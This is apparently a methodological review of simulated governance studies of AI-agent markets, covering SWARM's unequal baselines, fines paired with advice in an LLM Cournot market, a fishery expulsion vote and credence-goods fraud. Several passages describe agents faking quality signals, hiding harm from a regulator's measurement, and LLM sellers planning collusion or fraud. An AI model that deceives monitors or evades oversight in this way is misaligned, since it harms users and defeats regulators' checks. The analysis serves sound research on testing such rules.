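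Passing one check does not make up for failing another, so they make no claim about whether the rules work. The largest gains vanished as soon as the forms matched, but a faulty comparison is not evidence that the rules fail. In the equation at the start of this section, the second term can be large whatever the size or sign of the first. The corrected comparison gave different signs for different models, and each guest's result came from a single conversation.

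The market may also have given the rules little chance to affect the results. Two rounds of questions leave a hotel little time to work out what a guest would pay. Of the 60 guests in the full set, 43 had an outside option worth less than nothing, so they had reason to accept almost any offer. Even if the information rule had no effect here, it might matter where sellers can question buyers for longer and buyers have good alternatives. All the language-model results also come from small models of one family, acting as both buyer and seller. Zhu and Chang say they haven't shown the same problems in stronger models, or in markets where buyer and seller use different models.

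### SWARM's unequal baseline

The unintended difference in SWARM is in the list of settings, where anyone can read it, whereas the one in the hotel market was hidden in the code. Aiersilan and Savitt base their main claim on a market under strict governance that had the same toxicity as a baseline without rules (0.300) and 40.2 per cent less welfare. The two markets differ in the following ways besides the rules.

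| Setting | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| External harm from a harmful interaction | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight of reputation in payoffs | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Four of the strict market's seven agents were not honest, compared with two of five in the baseline, and one of the four did damage on purpose. Without governance, the strict market would probably be more toxic than the baseline. If the rules brought its toxicity down to 0.300, they improved safety, even though the improvement doesn't show in the two markets' matching figures.

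The payoffs could also distort the welfare comparison. When an interaction has a 0.7 probability of being beneficial, its expected surplus is $0.7\times2.0-0.3\times1.0=1.10$ in the baseline and $0.7\times2.5-0.3\times1.5=1.30$ in the strict market. An interaction of this quality was therefore worth 18 per cent more in the strict market before any deductions, so the rules may have destroyed more welfare than the headline figure indicates. But the additional bad agents may have caused some of the loss, and we can't determine from the comparison which effect was larger.

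Aiersilan and Savitt's tests of one setting at a time isolate each setting's effect better. The tests of the tax and the freeze threshold evidently took place inside the strict market, because the runs at that market's usual settings reproduce its welfare of 108.50 exactly. Raising the tax from zero to 10 per cent cut welfare from 136.15 to 108.50, or about 20 per cent, and toxicity did not fall. Here the tax does seem to reduce welfare without any benefit. Tightening the freeze threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 cut welfare more, by about 26 per cent, but it also lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300, a drop nearly three times the typical spread between seeds.

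People can disagree about whether an 8 per cent reduction in toxicity is worth losing a quarter of the market's welfare, but the claim that strict rules brought no safety benefit holds only against the easier baseline. Aiersilan and Savitt themselves call 0.35 the best threshold because toxicity is lowest there, which is hard to reconcile with their headline.

These tests still lack a run that keeps the strict market's seven agents and payoffs but switches off every rule. Each test varies one rule while the others stay on, and even a threshold of 0.80 would freeze an agent whose work is almost always harmful. The main experiments all ran on a laptop, so the missing run would take very little computing power.

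### Fines that arrive with advice

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same Cournot market in all three conditions, with the same models, costs and demand. But enforcement changes the prompt as well as the profits, because each company reads a new notice every round. All three sample notices in the paper include this advice: "Diversify across commodities; avoid durable market division/specialisation."

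Such advice matters because the collusion tier measures specialisation and market concentration. A model that follows the instructions will spread its output over both products and lower its score, even if the fines have no effect on it. The sample notices for companies under review or paying penalties also give the number of "clean" rounds a company has completed and the number it still needs. Enforcement therefore combines fines, a specific instruction and regular feedback, any of which might have reduced collusion.

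A condition with notices but no fines would help separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The detection program would run as before, and companies would still read their status and the advice. If the average tier stayed near the 3.10 seen without a rule, the fines would explain most of the drop under full enforcement. If it fell to about 1.8, as it did with full enforcement, the companies had mostly done what the prompt told them. The notices would have to leave out the current wording about penalties paid, since a model could check it against its profits. The reverse condition, in which fines reduce profits without any explanation, would show whether the models respond to money alone.

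Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could reply that text alone seems weak, because the written prohibition already forbids companies to specialise and leave other products to competitors, yet it hardly changed the average tier. But the prohibition is a fixed text that also tells each company to maximise its own profit. It doesn't recommend diversifying or give feedback on the company's conduct, so it tests a different kind of text from the notices.

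They could also cite the 427 fines and the enforcement actions in 81 of 90 runs. If the models had obeyed the notices, the program would have had much less to punish. This is good evidence that the models did not obey instantly, but weaker evidence that the fines themselves eventually changed their behavior, because a company that kept colluding received more advice along with its fines. They mention further pilot runs that varied how prominent the fines were, among other things, which might help answer this question, but they give no results.

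The best reply is probably that a regulator always announces its rules, so the notices are part of the institution. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the changes in behaviour to incentives and "public governance context" together. On this reading, their experiment is a fair test of the two combined, and the combination worked. But they also argue that penalties make compliance a company's most profitable choice, so nobody needs to rely on models following norms. It matters a great deal for that conclusion whether the models were avoiding fines or taking advice.

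### When the prompt changes the agent

Even perfect control conditions leave a problem peculiar to language models. A model fills in whatever its prompt leaves out, and it may fill in different details when the prompt mentions the rule. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of language-model research in psychology, describes an example from Gui and Toubia. When they raised a product's price in the prompt from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, so the product's price was not the only difference between the two simulations.

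Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that a simulated experiment can become something closer to an observational study, because changing the treatment can also change the simulated person. In a real trial, a patient's history is the same whichever treatment they receive, but a simulated person has no history beyond the prompt. If the prompt describes a 30-year-old man and a fitness coach talks to him in technical terms, the model may portray him as a serious athlete. If the coach speaks generally, the model may portray him as someone who seldom exercises. Any difference in satisfaction between the two simulations could then come from the coach's style or from the change in the man.

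To detect this, they ask the simulated person about something the treatment can't change, such as race or citizenship. They then compare the answers under treatments 0 and 1 using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\big|P(z\mid 1)-P(z\mid 0)\big|$$

where $P(z\mid 1)$ is the share of runs with answer $z$ under treatment 1. If 60 per cent of the simulated people report being citizens in one condition and 40 per cent in the other, the distance is 0.2. It should be close to zero, apart from sampling noise. Lin, Yun and colleagues found substantial distances for most of the models they tested, both in opinion surveys and in conversations with an assistant that praised or disparaged a book. Specifying more about each person often reduced the drift, especially when the details were relevant to the question. Adding general details such as income and education sometimes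 made it worse.

Their subjects are simulated humans, and the lesson applies only partly to simulated AI agents. An AI purchasing agent has no race or childhood to hold fixed. If a simulated agent reads a notice about fines and infers that its market is heavily policed, a deployed agent might well do the same, and that inference would then be part of the rule's effect. The inference becomes an error when the model is supposed to represent a company or person whose characteristics should stay fixed. A researcher could check for this error by asking the simulated company, in a separate branch of the conversation, how large it is or how long it has been in business.

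A model's behavior can depend on the layout of a prompt as well as its content. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described the same strategic player to a model in prose, in bullet points and in a table. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but by only one point for another model. A rule that adds a block of text to a prompt also changes its layout, and researchers can't assume that a given model will ignore this.

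### One expulsion law on different ballots

Rehm ran a separate experiment on how a rule is presented. In his simulated fishery, agents voted down almost every law that would expel a named member. He took one law from a run under fatal scarcity and put it to new votes. When the fish stock falls to a set threshold, this law limits catches to what each agent needs to survive, then removes any agent that still falls short. The original group had passed it when it would not yet have removed anyone, so their ballot did not name anyone to be removed.

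For the new votes, Rehm edited the threshold. In one version it was above the current stock, so the law would take effect at once, and the ballot preview named one agent that would be removed. In the other it was far below the current stock, so the preview showed no effects. Voters approved the first version 8.3 per cent of the time and the second 54.7 per cent. Rehm also tested matching laws that raised the struggling agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. Voters approved these 60.1 and 63.0 per cent of the time, so the threshold made little difference when no agent would be removed.

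When the preview was blank, the one-sentence summary on the ballot still mentioned the removal, and two thirds of the voters mentioned it when they gave their reasons. Replacing the summary with the law's full code lowered approval of both versions but left a wide gap between them, 4.2 per cent compared with 35.4 per cent.

The two versions of the law differ in more than their previews, although Rehm describes them as the same law passing at different rates. One removes an agent now, while the other removes an agent later and only if the stock collapses, so a voter who understood both perfectly could still prefer the second. Rehm therefore ran a follow-up that separately varied the timing and the naming of the victim. The table gives the approval rates.

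| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later, if stocks collapse | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing made a larger difference than naming the victim. Deferring the removal raised approval by 40 points when the victim wasn't named and by 24 when it was. Naming the victim lowered approval by 6 points when the removal was immediate and by 22 when it was deferred. Most of that 22-point drop came from voters who saw their own name, whose approval fell by 39 points, compared with 5.5 when the name was another agent's. Even this comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the name appeared in the list of effects for an immediate removal but in a separate warning for a deferred one.

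These votes matter for the main fishery experiment because every group that could legislate used the same kind of ballot. In the versions of fatal scarcity where agents voted, they passed 34.1 per cent of expulsion laws when the preview showed no victim and 6.2 per cent when it named one. The preview may therefore explain part of the apparent failure of self-government. Its effect is probably modest, since only 15 per cent of groups succeeded when a single ruler could enact every expulsion without a vote.

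## Scripted agent types as stand-ins for real agents

An "honest" or "deceptive" trader in SWARM is a labeled set of probability distributions. Such agents need little compute and are easy to inspect, and they are good enough for some questions. But a script fixes in advance how an agent responds to a rule, and often includes no response at all, so it can partly determine, before the first run, whether the rule will appear to work.

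### What a type consists of

Aiersilan and Savitt define each type by the signals it produces. The last column of the table shows $p$, the estimated probability that an interaction is beneficial, calculated with their formula for a typical interaction. This calculation assumes that checks find no fault and engagement stays neutral unless the script specifies otherwise.

| Type | Script | Typical $p$ |
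|---|---|---|
| Honest | Progress centred on 0.8 with a spread of 0.1; almost no repairs or rejected work | 0.81 |
| Opportunistic | Progress centred on 0.4 with a spread of 0.4; one repair per interaction on average | 0.67 |
| Deceptive | Progress near zero; few visible repairs; high engagement | up to 0.77 |
| Adversarial | Negative progress; frequent rejections | low, but at least 0.12 |
| Threshold dancer | Random draws rescaled to stay just within the freeze limit | depends on the limit |

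A deceptive agent that makes no progress but gets full marks on the other three signals has $\hat{v} = 0.6$, which gives $p \approx 0.77$. The honest agents in Aiersilan and Savitt's check of the formula averaged 0.742, so a skilled enough deceptive agent would look safer than an ordinary honest one. SWARM also uses $p$ to calculate the gains from each interaction, so the deceptive agent would add to measured welfare as if it had done useful work.

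The agents' labels also describe behavior that the code doesn't implement. Aiersilan and Savitt describe opportunistic agents as aiming for the highest immediate payoff. An agent with that aim would work more carefully if a rule lowered the payoff for careless work enough. But the scripted agent draws its progress from the same bell curve no matter how much the rule lowers its payoff.

Even within one project, the same label can mean different things. The software's download page, *SWARM* (Savitt, 2026), describes a deceptive agent as one that behaves honestly until others trust it and then exploits them. The deceptive agent in the paper fakes its signals from the start. A rule that makes old reputations fade might restrain an agent that relies on past good behaviour, but it would have little effect on one whose faked record always looks recent. A finding about "deceptive agents" could therefore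 hold for one script but not the other.

### Findings that were already in the script

Researchers can still learn from a simulation when they wrote every agent by hand, because the combined effect of many simple scripts is hard to foresee. They learn less from results that somebody could have predicted by reading the code.

The threshold dancers are the clearest case. Aiersilan and Savitt wrote them to exploit the boundary that a fixed limit creates, so the runs could not have shown that agents would do so, although the two conclude from them that fixed limits create boundaries for agents to exploit. The runs can show how much damage three such agents do in a population of eight, but even that depends on the generous assumption that the dancers know the exact limit. A real agent would have to work it out, perhaps by getting frozen a few times.

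The published description is also somewhat unclear about what the dancers do. It sets their $p$ just above the freeze limit, but the freeze applies to toxicity, which is $1-p$. The limit in their scenario was 0.80, and agents with $p$ just above 0.80 would be less toxic than the honest ones. The code presumably sets their toxicity just below 0.80 instead.

Other results follow from what the scripts leave out. Charging agents for harm didn't change toxicity, because nothing in the scripts connects the charge to the quality of the work. Audits also had little effect, because the scripts record penalties but don't make agents respond to them. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence had already reached its limit at low audit rates or that the penalties were too weak to change behaviour, but neither explanation fits these agents, which even a penalty a hundred times larger would not have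 deterred. The suggestion that fading reputations "demotivate" cooperative agents doesn't fit either, because the scripts give those agents no motivation.

Freezing is different because it removes agents from the market, which doesn't require their cooperation. The simulation's results on freezing are informative, although the scripts still determined much of them. Honest agents have an average toxicity of about 0.26, so a limit of 0.20 probably freezes them along with the others, which would explain why both welfare and safety were poor at that setting. Limits of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, which suggests that they froze the same agents at the same times. The best limit, 0.35, is a little above the honest average. If honest agents made more mistakes, that limit might freeze them too, even though it is meant to protect them.

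The slight rise in toxicity under higher taxes is harder to predict from the code. The tax can't alter the quality of any agent's work, so it must have changed which interactions went ahead. This effect emerged from running the simulation, and Aiersilan and Savitt should have explained it.

Results about the mix of agent types need similar care. *SWARM* reports a "phase transition" when between 37.5 and 50 per cent of agents are adversarial, which is the difference between three and four agents in a population of eight. This threshold may be accurate for the scripted attackers, but more patient or less competent real attackers could have a very different one.

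### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when governments used equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that such predictions were unreliable because the equations described how people had behaved under the old policy. People base their choices partly on the policy, so a new policy can change the equations.

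The relation between inflation and unemployment is the usual example. In past data, higher inflation tended to accompany lower unemployment. But if a government accepts more inflation to create jobs, the extra jobs disappear once workers and companies expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices.

In symbols, let $y$ be the outcome, $x$ the circumstances, $\lambda$ the policy and $\theta$ the numbers that describe how people behave. An analyst who estimates $\theta$ under policy $\lambda_0$ and keeps it fixed predicts

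$$y = F\big(x,\lambda_1,\theta(\lambda_0)\big)$$

for a new policy $\lambda_1$. The real outcome is $F\big(x,\lambda_1,\theta(\lambda_1)\big)$. The prediction is safe if $\theta$ hardly changes, which may be true of a small reform or one that few people notice. The critique gives no general reason to expect a large change, only a reason to check.

A scripted agent type is a $\theta$ that never changes. SWARM's position is weaker than that of the forecasters Lucas criticised. They had at least measured behaviour under some policy, but the honest agent's 0.8 and the opportunist's 0.4 were not taken from data. Besides the threshold dancer, SWARM has one type that reacts to a rule, the "adaptive adversarial" agent, which briefly does good work after a freeze until its record recovers and then returns to exploitation. It reacts only to freezing, and the programmer chose that reaction.

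### One rule, three verdicts

A toy example shows how much can depend on the reactions a script allows. Suppose an agent can work carefully, which earns it 1.0 and does harm of 0.2, or carelessly, which earns it 1.3 and does harm of 1.0. It may also be able to hide careless work. Hiding costs 0.1 and cuts the harm that the regulator measures from 1.0 to 0.1, while the true harm stays the same. The rule charges each agent $\rho$ times its measured harm. The payoffs are

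$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{careful:}&\quad 1.0-0.2\rho\\
\text{careless:}&\quad 1.3-1.0\rho\\
\text{careless and hidden:}&\quad 1.2-0.1\rho
\end{aligned}
$$

Three researchers test the rule, each with a different agent. The first scripts the agent to be careless whatever happens. The second lets it choose between careful and careless work, and it switches to careful work once the charge $\rho$ is high enough that $0.8\rho > 0.3$, or $\rho > 0.375$. The third also lets it hide careless work. Hiding beats open carelessness once $0.9\rho > 0.1$, or $\rho$ above about 0.11, and it beats careful work at every $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, they get the following results.

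| Agent | What it does | Payoff | Measured harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Careless | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Can choose careful work | Careful | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Can also hide | Careless and hidden | 1.15 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If the agent follows a fixed script, the charge appears to impose a cost and bring no benefit. If the agent can choose careful work, the charge cuts harm by 80 per cent. If the agent can hide harm, measured harm falls by 90 per cent but true harm stays the same, so the rule appears to work best in a case where it fails. Society also loses the 0.1 that the agent spends on hiding.

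Replacing an adaptive agent with a fixed one can therefore make a rule look too weak, by leaving out deterrence, or too strong, by leaving out evasion. Because the direction of the error is unpredictable, a researcher can't correct for it by adjusting the results up or down.

The example also shows that fixed scripts can mislead researchers about combinations of rules. Suppose the regulator adds audits that expose hidden work. At $\rho = 0.5$, the agent prefers careful work once hiding lowers its payoff by more than 0.35 in total, so the audits need to add an expected fine of more than 0.25. If the regulator audits a quarter of interactions, a fine slightly above 1.0 is enough. Together, the charge and the audits bring true harm down to 0.2. Neither would change the fixed script's behavior, so a researcher who tested them on it might discard both.

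### What adapted in SWARM's companion experiment

Aiersilan and Savitt cite their companion simulation, which has an adaptive acceptance threshold, as evidence that adaptation makes the harm charge effective. But they attribute the 34 per cent fall in toxicity and the 137 per cent rise in welfare to different causes in their summary of results and their discussion.

The summary attributes the recovery in welfare to the acceptance threshold, the standard an interaction must meet before it goes ahead. If only the threshold adapted, welfare recovered through selection, because bad agents found fewer partners while no agent behaved better. The discussion instead attributes the recovery to learning agents that improve the quality of their work after a rejection. A platform needs good screening to reproduce the selection effect, but to reproduce the learning effect it also needs agents that respond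 to rejection as the simulated ones did.

Neither explanation requires any agent to respond to the charge. The 34 and 137 per cent figures compare an adaptive market with a fixed one under the same full charge, so they measure the benefit of adaptation. To measure the benefit of the charge, one would have to compare adaptive markets with and without it. Aiersilan and Savitt also report that the adaptive version outperformed the fixed one at every level of the charge, but this is again evidence for adaptation rather than for charging.

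As described, the agents could only improve or be turned away. If they could also have inflated their signals, as the deceptive type does, they might have learned from rejection to fake quality better. The experiment is therefore closer to the middle row of the toy example than to the bottom one, and its good result is encouraging only for markets where quality is hard to fake.

### Markets that work with random traders

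The best defence of crude agents comes from economics. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. The market was a continuous double auction, the system most stock exchanges use, in which buyers and sellers post prices at any time and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an offer. Each buyer had a private value for the goods and each seller a private cost. The programs had no memory or strategy and could not learn.

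Gode and Sunder tried two versions of trading programs that bid at random. The unconstrained traders could bid anything, including prices at which they would lose money. In the constrained version, a buyer could not bid above its value and a seller could not ask less than its cost. Economists judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, the share of the greatest possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. With the constraint, efficiency came close to 100 per cent. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) explains that this was comparable to markets with human traders, and that the unconstrained programs did badly.

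In a small market, for example, two buyers might value an item at $10 and $6, and two sellers might be able to supply one each for $3 and $8. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $3 seller, for a gain of $7. Traders who choose prices at random may instead pair the $10 buyer with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer with the $3 seller, for a total gain of $5, or 71 per cent of the maximum. But a random bid of up to $10 usually beats one of up to $6, and the $3 seller usually undercuts the $8 seller. The auction accepts the best prices first, so the $10 buyer and the $3 seller tend to trade with each other even though they choose their prices at random.

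Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction and didn't depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. If that is right, a researcher comparing two auction designs doesn't need realistic traders. Some evidence from real markets supports this. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) thought that an institution's constraints may sometimes matter more than strategy. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, they tested a model with random orders on data from the London Stock Exchange. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008), a survey of the wider literature, reports that such models predict successfully in some cases.

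This suggests that crude agent types are not in themselves a reason to reject a governance simulation. A rule that works by restricting which transactions can happen might work for almost any agents.

### How much of the result came from the traders

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price among random traders can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Cliff and Bruten could predict the size of the gap by calculating probabilities, without running a market. They argued that prices appeared to converge in the 1993 experiments because of the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. Cliff and Bruten's own "zero-intelligence-plus" traders, which had a simple form of learning, matched human data much more closely.

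In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute the conclusion about efficiency too. Gode and Sunder called their constraint a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. A real exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the goods are worth to her, because its organisers don't know that value. Gjerstad and Shachat observe that to enforce the second limit, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers, search them and confiscate their spare cash.

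On their reading, the constraint is a property of the traders, because an agent that refuses every losing trade has a basic form of rationality. The programs without the constraint did not reach efficient outcomes. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, a 2009 paper on the method behind these models, likewise finds the random traders more rational than economists had believed. The 1993 experiment still shows that very little intelligence is enough for efficiency in this auction, but part of what it attributes to the institution came from the traders' script.

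Gjerstad and Shachat also compared how far prices spread within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 with the constrained random traders and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 in a model with simple learning, where traders use past bids and trades to estimate how likely an offer is to succeed. The constrained random traders therefore did well on efficiency but very badly on price stability. Sunder himself, in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), holds that only some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence.

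A researcher therefore has to justify using a scripted agent type separately for each outcome. For example, SWARM's scripts might be adequate for counting how many interactions a freeze prevents but useless for predicting how much harm a charge deters.

### When a scripted type is good enough

*Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wright and Wellman, 2018) offers a practical test. Wright and Wellman simulated a market with 16 random traders and a dealer who was always ready to buy and sell. The random traders came in ten variants, which demanded different amounts of profit. They first found mixtures of variants in which no trader could gain by switching to another variant. Then they replaced one trader with a program that learned by trial and error, using information such as current prices and recent trades.

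The learner found a more profitable strategy against all 20 mixtures that Wright and Wellman tested. Against one well-tuned market, however, it earned only 1.4 per cent more than the random traders (468.1 compared with 461.8). Several badly chosen variants lost more than that. They conclude that random traders are acceptable if researchers tune them first. The tuned traders did well partly because they accepted a good price at once instead of holding out for a better one. When Wright and Wellman removed this simple reaction, the learner's average advantage rose from 4.7 to 10.9.

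The quantity they measured is called regret, meaning the most an agent could gain by abandoning its script while everyone else keeps to theirs. For a study of governance rules, it has to be measured with the rule and without it:

$$R(\rho)=\max_{s}\,u(s,\rho)-u(s_{\text{script}},\rho)$$

Here $u(s,\rho)$ is the payoff from behaviour $s$ when the charge is $\rho$. In the toy example, the careless script has zero regret without a charge, because carelessness has the highest payoff. With $\rho = 0.5$ and the option to hide, its regret is $1.15 - 0.80 = 0.35$. This illustrates the Lucas critique, because a researcher who validated the script only in the market without the rule would have found nothing wrong with it.

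Even a script with low regret can produce a very different amount of harm from the agent's best behaviour. For the agent that can't hide, with $\rho = 0.4$, careful work has a payoff of 0.92 and careless work 0.90. The careless script therefore has a regret of only 0.02, but switching to careful work would cut harm from 1.0 to 0.2. Researchers should therefore check the harm done by nearly-best behaviours as well as their payoffs.

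Scripts are better stand-ins for agents that can't or won't respond to the rule. A malfunctioning agent sends the same faulty orders whether or not it is fined, so a fixed script can represent it well, and a test of freezing or filtering such agents may be informative. The same is true over periods too short for agents to adapt. Results are also more credible if they hold under large changes to the distributions, because they then don't depend on whether an opportunist's average progress is really 0.4. None of this applies to fines, taxes and harm charges on agents that pursue profit, because those rules work mainly by changing what such agents choose to do.

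Learning agents would let a simulation capture deterrence and some forms of evasion, but they may need much longer runs. In *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Cliff (2021) gave randomly bidding traders a parameter that controls how urgently they bid, and let each trader keep adjusting it towards whatever earned the most. Because all the traders were adjusting at once, a setting that earned a lot at one time could earn little later. The population's strategies sometimes stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of interactions and then changed. SWARM's main runs last 300 steps. With learning agents, runs that short might end before the agents had found the weakness in a rule, which would make the rule look better than it is.

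What the agents can learn also matters. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain et al., 2022) distinguishes agents that tune the settings of one strategy from agents that can develop a different kind of strategy. It cites estimates that real short-term trading strategies stop working after three or four months, so traders must keep inventing new ones. In the paper's simulation of American stock markets, detailed trading rules and learning agents reproduced known patterns in real prices better than a simpler baseline did. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic under existing rules, but traders could still react to a new rule in ways that the old data don't contain.

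A researcher can instead optimise agents against the rule, searching for the behaviour that earns the most under it or does the most damage, however unlikely a real agent is to find that behaviour. In the toy example, the researcher would find hiding immediately and see that the charge needs audits to support it. If a rule still reduces true harm when agents behave in the most damaging way available, its success no longer depends on guesses about how many agents are honest. If it fails, it may still be useful against ordinary agents, and its designers know which behaviour to watch for.

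Both methods can find only behavior that the simulation allows, so neither would discover order splitting if the programmer had left it out.

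## Language models as stand-ins for other language models

An LLM agent may split orders even if nobody anticipated it when designing the simulation. The agent may also use the same model, prompt and tools that a company plans to deploy.

This advantage applies to claims about one model with one prompt. Governance studies usually make broader claims, about "self-interested sellers", "adversarial agents" or LLM agents in general. For those claims, the model in the sandbox is again a stand-in, either for agents with a disposition it may not have or for other models that may behave differently.

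### Does the prompt produce the disposition?

Aiersilan and Savitt gave adversarial system prompts to LLM agents, including some that ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and report that the models' safety training held. This makes the models poor stand-ins for attackers, since a real attacker would choose a model that complies or retrain one until it does. If an "adversarial" agent keeps trading honestly, toxicity stays low with or without the rule, and the experiment can't show how well the rule works against an attack.

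A prompt can also produce only half of what it describes. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for credence goods, which are services such as medical treatment or legal advice where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and cured only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both. A cure was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment before buyers chose a seller. Without further rules, a seller could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

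A seller who cares only about money will always do exactly that. If $\bar{p}$ is the price of the expensive treatment, a buyer who sees this coming expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10-\bar{p}=5-\bar{p}$$

and should stay away unless that is at least 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, so $\bar{p}$ can be at most 3, which still leaves the seller a profit of 1. Competing profit-maximisers should therefore charge 3.

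Erlei and Meub told some of the sellers "Your only objective is to maximize your own payoff". In markets that lasted a single round, these sellers posted average prices of 5 and 7 and intended to cheat every buyer, but no buyer came, so they earned nothing. In another condition, sellers with a different prompt posted 2 and 6 and attracted almost every buyer. A selfish seller who had copied those prices and then cheated would probably have made about 4 per customer. The sellers told to maximize their payoff therefore planned to cheat but failed to maximize it. The prompt also had little effect on their dishonesty, because sellers with no stated objective planned the same fraud. Only prompts about fairness or the total payoff reduced the planned fraud, and they removed most of it.

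The buyers were no better at the game. Under a "verifiability" rule, sellers must charge for the treatment they actually give, so a buyer can work out from the prices which treatment a seller would rather provide. The selfish sellers charged 5 and 9 on average, which gave them a margin of 3 on either treatment and so no reason to mistreat anyone. No buyer bought from them, although an honestly treated buyer could expect a gain of 3. Sellers without an objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable whatever the buyer's problem. Every buyer bought from these sellers, despite an expected gain of only 1, less than they would get by not buying. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at the price level and ignored the incentives the prices gave sellers.

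Whether any of this is a flaw depends on the question. The simulation shows what GPT-5.1 does in such a market, but not how a rule affects profit-maximising sellers, although the prompt could lead readers to think it does.

A longer version of the experiment shows that the difference matters for rules. The same eight agents traded for 16 rounds, and Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets per condition. In half of the conditions, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, which is a simple reputation system. The table gives the four buyers' combined income in the markets without verifiability. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market in every round.

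| Sellers' prompt | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 160 | 55 |
| No objective | 103 | 184 |

The reputation system cut buyers' income by about two thirds under one seller prompt and raised it by almost four fifths under another that differed by one sentence. Both effects are far larger than chance would produce, so a researcher who had tried only one prompt would have reported a clear result about reputation systems, and its direction would have depended on the wording of that prompt.

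Some role prompts do work as written. In a separate experiment, Rehm asked agents from the fishery to vote on a law that would expel them, and added one sentence to some of the ballots. Under fatal scarcity, 34 per cent approved their own removal without an added sentence, 91 per cent did after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent did after an instruction to act in their own interest. When fish were plentiful, the same sentences made little difference. So a prompt that produces selfishness in one situation may do nothing in another. A researcher therefore has to check the role in the market where the rule will be tested, as Zhu and Chang tried to do with their hotel. A useful check would be to raise the reward for cheating and see whether the supposedly selfish agent cheats more.

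### Which model is in the sandbox

The written prohibition in the Cournot market hardly changed collusion on average, but the collusion tier rose by 0.67 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini and fell by 0.80 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast.

These differences could partly be due to chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.05 tiers between runs, both with the prohibition and without any rule. With 15 runs in each condition, chance alone would typically shift the difference between conditions by about $1.05\sqrt{2/15}\approx 0.38$ tiers (the standard error). The rise for GPT-5 Mini is 1.7 times that and the fall for Grok is 2.1 times, so neither is strong evidence on its own. The gap between the two reactions is 1.47 tiers, or 2.7 times its own standard error. The evidence that the models react differently is therefore stronger than the evidence for either reaction,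 but somewhat weaker than the 2.7 figure implies, because these are the two most extreme of six pairings. Enforcement lowered collusion in every pairing, which is a good reason to have more confidence in the direction of its effect.

Results in the fishery varied similarly. Under abundance, self-government helped five of the eight models and hurt one. Models can differ even when they understand a law equally well. When Rehm put a deferred expulsion to the vote, GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned the expulsion in 95 per cent of its stated reasons and never approved it, whereas every Claude Haiku 4.5 voter that mentioned it voted in favour.

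Many studies nevertheless use one model. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a rule against false advertising in a market where every agent ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Sellers earn $1 for honestly selling a low-quality product, $4 for honestly selling a high-quality one, and $6 for passing off low quality as high. Under the rule, sellers may back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and a seller caught falsely claiming high quality loses $8, which turns the $6 gain into a $2 loss. Over five runs per condition, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run when warrants were added to a reputation system, and total sales rose from 357 to 462.

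The study uses one model to separate the effect of the rule from differences in capability between models. This is reasonable, because the two conditions are easier to compare when the agents are the same. A platform that intends to run only GPT-4o needs no other model tested, but for anyone else the study is a sample of one model.

The same model can behave very differently when the simulation changes. In a further test, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and gave them news of financial trouble, which was meant to tempt them into fraud. Yet under the reputation system alone, sellers made between 7.4 and 9.8 deceptive sales per run, compared with 45.8 in the main experiment. This drop was larger than the one the warrants had brought. Lei and colleagues point out that sellers in the main experiment could not exchange messages. If the messages explain the drop, the size of the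 warrants' benefit depends heavily on whether sellers can communicate.

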